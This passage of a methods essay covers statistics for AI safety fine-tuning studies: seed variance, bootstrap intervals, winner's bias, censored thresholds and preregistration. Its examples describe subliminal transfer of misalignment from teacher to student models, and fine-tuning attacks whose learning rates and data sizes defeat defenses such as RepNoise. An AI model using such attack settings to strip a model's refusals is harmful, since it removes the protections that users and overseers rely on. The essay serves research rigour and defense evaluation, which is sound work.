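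The best summary depends on the claim. A claim about attackers needs the worst case within a bound, and a claim about the margin of safety for ordinary users needs a threshold dose. When the summaries disagree, as they do for J and K, calling one "safer" is too vague unless the paper specifies for whom.

### A gap that tripled with more training

The choice of dose matters in a comparison by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's misalignment from training data that look harmless, and compared three ways to train the student. Supervised fine-tuning trained the student on the teacher's answers. Off-policy distillation also used those answers, but the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In on-policy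 distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored each token.

They tried six learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ for each method and kept the best run. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average share of misaligned answers was:

| Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.9% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
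| Off-policy distillation | 40.2% | 43.0% | 43.5% |

The gap between supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation grew from 2.9 points to 8.7, so someone who stopped after one epoch could have concluded that the two methods transfer about the same amount of misalignment. But more training doesn't always widen differences. Over the same period, the gap between the two kinds of distillation shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. For Qwen3-14B, the gap between supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation fell from about 15.7 points to 9.5.

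The sweep makes it less likely that a badly chosen learning rate caused these gaps, and Askin and colleagues report similar results at rates from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. But the per-epoch figures cover only the best rate for each method, so they don't show whether a higher rate would have closed the gap in the first epoch.

The smallest differences are also unreliable. Another table in the paper gives averages of 29.8%, 41.2% and 39.9% for the same three methods on Llama, which reverses the order of the two kinds of distillation. Each average covers 12 teachers and 12 sets of 400 prompts, or up to 57,600 answers, so random word choice should contribute an error of only about 0.2 points. Something else must explain why the tables differ by up to 3.7 points. The 8.7-point gap is more credible because it is also large in the other table, at 11.4 points.

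### Where the uncertainty comes from

If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of 200 independent requests, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 points. This describes how much the rate would vary with another 200 requests to the same model. It says nothing about how much a second training run would differ. At least four sources of error affect a safety score:

| Source | What helps |
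| --- | --- |
| Sampled answers | More answers to each prompt |
| Choice of prompts | More prompts |
| Judge error | Human labels for some of the answers |
| Seeds | More training runs |

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes running a model several times from asking how its score would change with other questions from the same source.

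The 2.8 points also assume one answer to each of 200 prompts. If the group instead samples ten answers to each of 20 prompts, answers to the same prompt will tend to agree. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large and the standard error rises to 6.6 points.

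Judge error doesn't average out. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is 20% for one model and 60% for another, the measured rates will be 22% and 56%, which shrinks the difference from 40 points to 34. If human labels establish the judge's two error rates, researchers can recover the true rate as (measured rate − 0.05)/0.85. This works only if the error rates are the same for both models, which is doubtful when training has changed how one of them writes.

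Variation between seeds is often the largest source of uncertainty. With the between-seed standard deviation of 4 points from the earlier examples, one run with 200 answers has a total standard error of 4.9 points. Raising the number of answers to 10,000 lowers it only to 4.0 points.

### Resample runs first, then prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new datasets from the observed one, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. The simplest version pools the answers from all runs and draws from the pool, as if each answer were independent. The hierarchical bootstrap keeps the structure of the experiment:

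1. Draw as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen run, draw prompts with replacement. If there are several answers per prompt, draw among those too.
3. Calculate the summary, such as the average rate or the area under the curve.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Suppose that five runs give harmful answers to 12%, 15%, 18%, 22% and 33% of 200 prompts, for an average of 20%. Pooling all 1,000 answers gives an interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%, whereas the hierarchical bootstrap gives about 13% to 27%.

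In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, ordinary tests that ignored how the data were grouped found false effects more than 45% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. *Commutator Memory* (2026), a paper on steering language models, reports a real experiment with three seeds and ten trials per seed. Its bootstrap intervals excluded zero for all six pairs of datasets when the 30 trials were treated as independent, but for only three pairs when seeds were resampled first.

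The hierarchical bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. With one run, the first step always chooses that run, so the interval leaves out variation between seeds. Even five runs are few. A standard t-interval on the five averages above goes from about 10% to 30%, which is wider than the bootstrap interval and probably a better measure of the uncertainty.

To compare two methods, the group should resample each method's runs separately but use the same drawn prompts for both, so that an unusually hard set of prompts affects both. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning under limits on answer length, pairs its comparisons by question in this way. It also draws 95% bands around whole curves and notes that they are pointwise. A pointwise band should contain the true value at any one dose 95% of the time, but it is less likely to contain the whole curve.

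### Why the best of 40 settings looks too good

Suppose that 40 settings all have a true harmful rate of 20%, and the group measures each with a standard error of 2.8 points. The highest score will almost certainly be above 20%, because it belongs to whichever setting had the most misleading measurement. From values in Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, the highest of 20 equally good candidates looks 1.87 standard errors too high on average, and the highest of 50 looks 2.25 too high. For 40, the figure is about 2.16, so the expected error is

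2.16 × 2.8 ≈ 6 points

The group would report a worst case of 26%, or 14% if it were looking for the safest setting, even though every setting here is equally harmful. This is separate from the expected best score discussed earlier, which rises with more trials because some settings really are more harmful.

The bias is smaller when the settings' true rates differ, because a high score is then more likely to reflect a high true rate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points across the 40 settings, the overstatement falls from 6 points to about 3.

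Using the same prompts for every setting also reduces the upward bias in the best score. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter model using 64 questions from MMLU-Pro. The best score was 18.9 points too high on average when each configuration answered a different eight questions, and 3.1 points too high when all eight configurations answered the same 64. Part of the improvement came from having eight times as many answers per configuration, which takes more computation. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that the bias comes from sampling noise and also affects private benchmarks, so keeping the prompts secret would not help.

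The remedy is to test the chosen setting again and report the new score. Similarly, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of questions to select a configuration and another to score it. In its experiments, reporting the selected configuration's original score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default.

A claim about a fine-tuning setting needs to be checked with both new prompts and new seeds. Testing the original model on new prompts shows whether it is as harmful as it seemed, and retraining with new seeds shows whether the setting usually produces such a model. An attacker needs only one harmful model, so if the original model is still harmful on new prompts, it remains a valid counterexample to a robustness claim even if every retrained model is safe.

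Retesting only the highest-scoring setting will, on average, somewhat underestimate the worst case, because that setting may not be the most harmful one. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, the shortfall was 0.4 points with shared questions and 2.5 with separate ones. Retesting the top few settings would reduce the risk of missing the worst one, but picking the highest of the new scores brings back a little of the original upward bias.

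### Runs that never reach the threshold

With Method K, the model never answers as many as half of harmful requests, so the threshold dose is unknown but must be above 10⁻³ if the curve keeps rising. Statisticians call such a value censored. The low-rate runs on Qwen3-235B that still showed the unwanted behavior when training stopped were also censored, which adds to the fourfold uncertainty in the measured thresholds.

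Leaving out censored runs makes a method look less safe than it is, because it removes the runs that resisted longest. The cancer databases that Pozdeyev and colleagues compared used other shortcuts: one database recorded the highest tested dose as the threshold, and another extrapolated the curve beyond the tested doses, which gave high and inaccurate values. An earlier comparison of these databases had capped up to 98% of the thresholds for some drugs, which made the databases seem to agree more closely than they did.

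Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses what is known about each censored run. The Kaplan–Meier method calculates the share of runs still below the threshold. Each time a run crosses, it multiplies the current share by

1 − (runs that cross now / runs still under observation and below the threshold)

Suppose that a group trains five models with different seeds and checks when each first answers half of harmful requests. One run ends early, at step 200, because of a hardware fault:

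| Step | Event | Runs under observation | Share still below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | One run crosses | 5 | 80% |
| 150 | One run crosses | 4 | 60% |
| 200 | One run ends without crossing | 3 | 60% |
| 250 | One run crosses | 2 | 30% |
| 400 | The last run ends without crossing | 1 | 30% |

The median threshold is step 250, where the share first falls below half. Leaving out the two censored runs would give a median of 150, and counting them as crossings at their last step would give 200. The average threshold is unknown because nobody knows when the last run would have crossed.

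The method assumes that runs end for reasons unrelated to crossing the threshold. This holds for a run stopped by a hardware fault. It fails for a run that ends because the model has broken, since a broken model may never give a useful harmful answer. In that case, the group should count breaking as a separate outcome and report what share of runs crossed the threshold first, broke first or did neither. Statisticians call crossing and breaking competing risks, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* applies this idea to right, wrong and unfinished answers.

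A log-rank test can compare two methods while accounting for censoring, but it needs a reasonable number of runs. With three runs per method, even if every run of one method crosses before any run of the other, random relabeling would produce a separation this complete 10% of the time.

Survival methods suit the step axis best, because one run passes through every step count up to its last. A run at one learning rate shows only whether that rate was enough, so the equivalent of a patient in a survival study on the learning-rate axis is a whole sweep with one seed.

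### Fitted S-curves or straight lines?

Pharmacologists usually estimate thresholds and slopes by fitting an S-shaped curve:

response = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (D/dose)^slope)

where D is the dose halfway between bottom and top. The curve uses all the points at once, so one noisy measurement has less influence. But it has four adjustable numbers, and J and K have only five points each. It also can't describe a response that peaks and then falls, as harmfulness scores can when a model breaks.

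The top of a curve is the hardest part to estimate if the sweep stops too early. Pozdeyev and colleagues trusted it only if at least two tested doses were beyond the curve's upper bend. For K, a curve from 2% to 40% bends at about 33%, and two points (38% and 40%) are beyond that. For J, the bend is at 75% or higher and only one point is beyond it, so J's top could be 90% or 100%.

In such cases, Pozdeyev and colleagues fixed the top at 100%. For J, this gives a threshold dose of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, close to the 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ in the summary table, which comes from a straight line between neighboring points on a log scale. For K, fixing the top at 100% would be a serious mistake, because the curve would predict a crossing above 10⁻³ even though K appears to have leveled off.

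Fits can also become unstable when harmful answers are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fitted a related model to answers from 20 test items. The standard calculation gave a p-value of 0.025 for an effect on harmful answers, but a bootstrap over the items gave 0.18, because harmful answers barely varied in a few of the resampled datasets.

With five or six learning rates, straight lines between the points are usually better for the main result, because any reader can check them against the points. Drawing them still requires an assumption about the response between tested rates, so a paper should also report the tested rates on either side of the crossing, which for J are 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴.

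## How are favorable settings selected, and what guards against it?

When summaries of the same two curves disagree, a group that prefers method J can report the response at 10⁻⁴, and a group that prefers K can report the peak. Picking a summary, learning rate or seed because it gives the desired answer, and hiding the others, is misconduct. But honest researchers can produce the same bias by making reasonable choices after seeing some of the results.

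*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate toward it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other options. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

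### Selection without intent

One common mistake is to stop searching when the expected result appears. Suppose a defense does nothing, and a group compares one defended run with one undefended run at each learning rate. If the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, the defended model will look at least 5 points safer about 19% of the time. If the group tries up to five rates and stops at the first gap that large, it has a 65% chance of finding one. This can happen without any cheating. A disappointing result looks like a bug or a badly chosen learning rate, so researchers try again, but they have little reason to rerun a result they expected.

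Researchers also tend to tune their own method more than the baseline. They know which of their method's options matter and have usually spent months getting it to work, while they run the baseline at the settings its paper recommends.

Many groups take their learning rate from an earlier paper. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways to train a classifier of unsafe prompts, cites a 2024 study for its rates of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, takes its settings for several datasets from earlier work. Nobody chose an inherited rate to favor the new result, and sharing a rate makes papers easier to compare. But if the first paper happened to use a low rate, later papers will all test the same low rate, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

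A small sweep can show whether a fixed learning rate gives misleading results. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well safety methods survive harmless fine-tuning, varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and the ranking of representative methods stayed the same. This supports the benchmark's use of a rate in the middle of that range, though the ranking could change above 10⁻⁴.

Averaging can also flatter a defense, as it did when the TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks that were mostly similar.

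Selection can exaggerate a danger just as easily. The original study of emergent misalignment found a much higher rate of misaligned answers on questions picked for their interesting results than on questions fixed in advance. Researchers can also select seeds. Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness scores differ by up to 9 points between seeds, so a paper warning about fine-tuning could report only the highest score. A paper that compared an undefended run at the highest score with a defended run at the lowest could make a useless defense appear to lower harmfulness by 9 points.

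Reporting the most harmful run is legitimate if the question is what an attacker could achieve, but it misleads readers who take that run as the usual effect of fine-tuning.

### An audit of 64 LoRA papers

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often researchers tune the learning rate. They examined 64 papers proposing variants of LoRA and comparing them with standard LoRA. Of these, 54 came from major conferences and journals, and ten were influential or recent preprints. They found that 46 of the 64 papers presented results at a fixed learning rate.

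They counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper had tried at least three values for standard LoRA. The 46 papers therefore include some that tried two values, and could include some that tuned only their own method. Many papers that did tune the rate reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the range tested included the best rate for each method.

Lee and colleagues then ran their own sweeps. These are some of their accuracies for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, at a batch size of 64:

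| Learning rate | Standard LoRA | PiSSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

A comparison run only at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would show PiSSA ahead of standard LoRA by 4.6 points, while one run only at 1.1 × 10⁻³ would show standard LoRA ahead by 4.3. With each method at its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points. Across the models and tasks tested, tuned methods generally finished within 1% to 2% of each other, and the largest gap in the comparison across LoRA ranks was 2.15 points. The original PiSSA paper reported an improvement of around 10% on grade-school mathematics.

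The audit doesn't show that anyone chose a rate because it favored their method. The new experiments also covered only models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues mention that they did not test LoRA-One, a variant whose developers reported an advantage of about 2% after a thorough sweep.

More importantly, the audit covers capability papers, which measure skills such as mathematics and coding. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for safety papers, so the figure of 46 out of 64 may not apply to them. The closest evidence is about whether the learning rate matters, not how often researchers hold it fixed. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites two studies that found early defenses sensitive to the learning rate and number of epochs. *Antidote* (2024) tested four existing defenses, including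 RepNoise, and found that models tended to become more harmful at larger learning rates and with more epochs.

### What the RepNoise paper disclosed

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced RepNoise in *Representation Noising* and reported several ways to defeat it. In their main test on harmful questions, attacks at learning rates up to 8 × 10⁻⁵ never raised the protected model's harmfulness score above 0.13, while the undefended model reached 0.74. In the appendix, they report that an attack at 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 examples succeeded. They state in the limitations section that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise, and they warn in a footnote that it is not yet a comprehensive defense.

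They also disclosed that the defense depends heavily on its own training settings. They found these settings with a grid search, and a full grid of the values they list would have 630 combinations. Doubling the defense's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ raised the harmfulness score after an attack from 0.12 to 0.74, about the same as with no defense. Training the defense for two epochs instead of one raised it to 0.78.

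The appendix also gives harmfulness scores for three seeds. Each row is one attack, with its learning rate and number of examples:

| Attack | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Seed 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 examples | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 unless they stated otherwise, and they write that they chose it randomly. The table gives no reason to doubt this. If one seed in three produces a strong defense, a random choice will land on it a third of the time, and 42 is a very common default in machine learning. But the main results still come from the best of the three seeds in the table.

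How much that matters depends on what the seed controls, which the table doesn't specify. If it affects the defense's training, a defender could fairly train several models and release the most resistant one, as long as new attacks confirm its resistance. If it affects the attack, the relevant result is from the seed where the defense does worst. Qi and colleagues later varied the attack's seed against the released model and found that some attacks succeeded.

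A careful reader of the appendix would not have been surprised by that result, but the main table showed the defense passing every test. Adding the attack at 3 × 10⁻⁴ to that table would have made the defense's limit much easier to see.

### What the safeguards cost and what they miss

Preregistration addresses selection most directly. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes it as publishing a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses, experiments and analysis before starting, and later reporting any departures from it. For a sweep, the plan should list the learning rates, seeds, capability bound and primary summary. Vaccaro points out that researchers can register a whole grid and a rule for combining its results.

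The plan can also leave room for adjustments. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the tuning procedure instead of the final values. A group could commit in advance to extending the learning-rate range tenfold if every run still refuses at least half of harmful requests.

In psychology, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, according to Vaccaro. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selection, although researchers who choose to preregister may also differ in other ways. The main drawback is the time planning takes. If a group later realizes that its planned analysis was poor, it can also report a better one, as long as it labels that one as unplanned.

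Even with preregistration, a group can run the sweep privately and register only the version that worked. In a preregistration template, Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose pilot experiments, but a dishonest group could leave some out. Some critics argue that preregistration is pointless when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes hidden searches easier. This also applies to fine-tuning small models, where a run may cost only a few dollars.

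Reporting every run takes almost no extra work after the runs are done, and software can enforce it. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), the analysis program stops if any cell of the planned grid is missing. A sweep could use the same check and record diverged runs as failures instead of leaving them blank. The check can't detect runs done outside the plan.

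Researchers can state in one sentence how they chose the final setting. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports tuning each of 16 configurations for stable improvement in reward and running each with one seed. Tuning for reward did not directly select the most harmful models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports taking seeds in order from one list and not selecting any checkpoint by its performance. Readers still have to trust such statements, and a neutral rule can favor one method by accident.

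Readers can check some of these statements against published logs, depending on what the logs contain. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) released 6,400 labels but not the answers that were labeled, so readers can recalculate one of the main tables but can't check whether the judge labeled the answers correctly. If harmful answers are too dangerous to publish, a group could share them with vetted researchers. Publishing code helps others repeat the final experiment, but Vaccaro notes that it doesn't reveal the settings researchers tried and abandoned.

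Outsiders often can't repeat experiments on closed models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes current practice as "optional, fragmented, and unstandardised". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, whose risk report Anthropic published with key sections redacted.

For robustness claims, the most valuable safeguard is to let other people choose the attack settings. Hossain and colleagues did this in TamperBench by searching the same range of attack settings for every defense, so no defender could pick a weak attack. When they tuned two of the defenses themselves, they gave each a 30-trial search. This safeguard takes a second research group's time, and that group may be biased too. Researchers testing a rival's defense benefit if it fails, and may run it at unsuitable settings. For example, *Antidote* tests RepNoise but also proposes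 another defense, though its finding about high learning rates agrees with what Rosati and colleagues disclosed. The original developers should be able to check that outsiders applied their defense correctly, but not to veto the attacks.

### A reporting checklist and an example

| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Existence, robustness, typical effect or comparison, and the settings it covers |
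| Training | Model, data, learning rates, schedule, steps, batch size, trained weights, and LoRA rank and α |
| Range | Who chose it and why, including inherited rates and pilot runs |
| Runs | Number planned, finished, failed and excluded, with seeds |
| Selection | The rule behind the headline setting, and any retest on new seeds and prompts |
| Baselines | Search range and number of trials for each method |
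| Controls | Matched harmless data, accuracy on the trained task, and capability loss |
| Scoring | Prompts, judge, judge errors and treatment of incoherent answers |
| Results | Every point on the curve, the primary summary and uncertainty across seeds |
| Records | Registered plan, departures from it, logs, and anything withheld |

In an invented study, a group suspects that customer-service conversations in which the agent agrees to everything will weaken a model's refusals. Its control data are the same conversations with occasional polite refusals. The results paragraph could read:

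> We registered five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, three seeds and one primary measure, the gap in refusal rate between test and control models at the highest learning rate where both lost less than 5 points on MMLU-Pro. We used four pilot runs to set the top of the range. The appendix lists all 30 planned runs, including one control run that diverged at 10⁻³. The original 8-billion-parameter model refused 95% of 500 harmful requests. The highest learning rate within the MMLU-Pro limit was 3 × 10⁻⁴, where test models refused 41% and control models 83%, a gap of 42 points (95% interval across seeds, 32 to 52). The gap was 17 points at 10⁻⁴ (7 to 27), 2 points at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and zero at 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, accuracy on new conversations rose only from 52% to 54%, so the lack of a gap there is not evidence that the data are safe. All runs used LoRA (rank 32, α = 64), a constant learning rate and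 400 steps in batches of 32. We conclude that these data weaken this model's refusals at learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. We did not test longer training, other schedules or other models.
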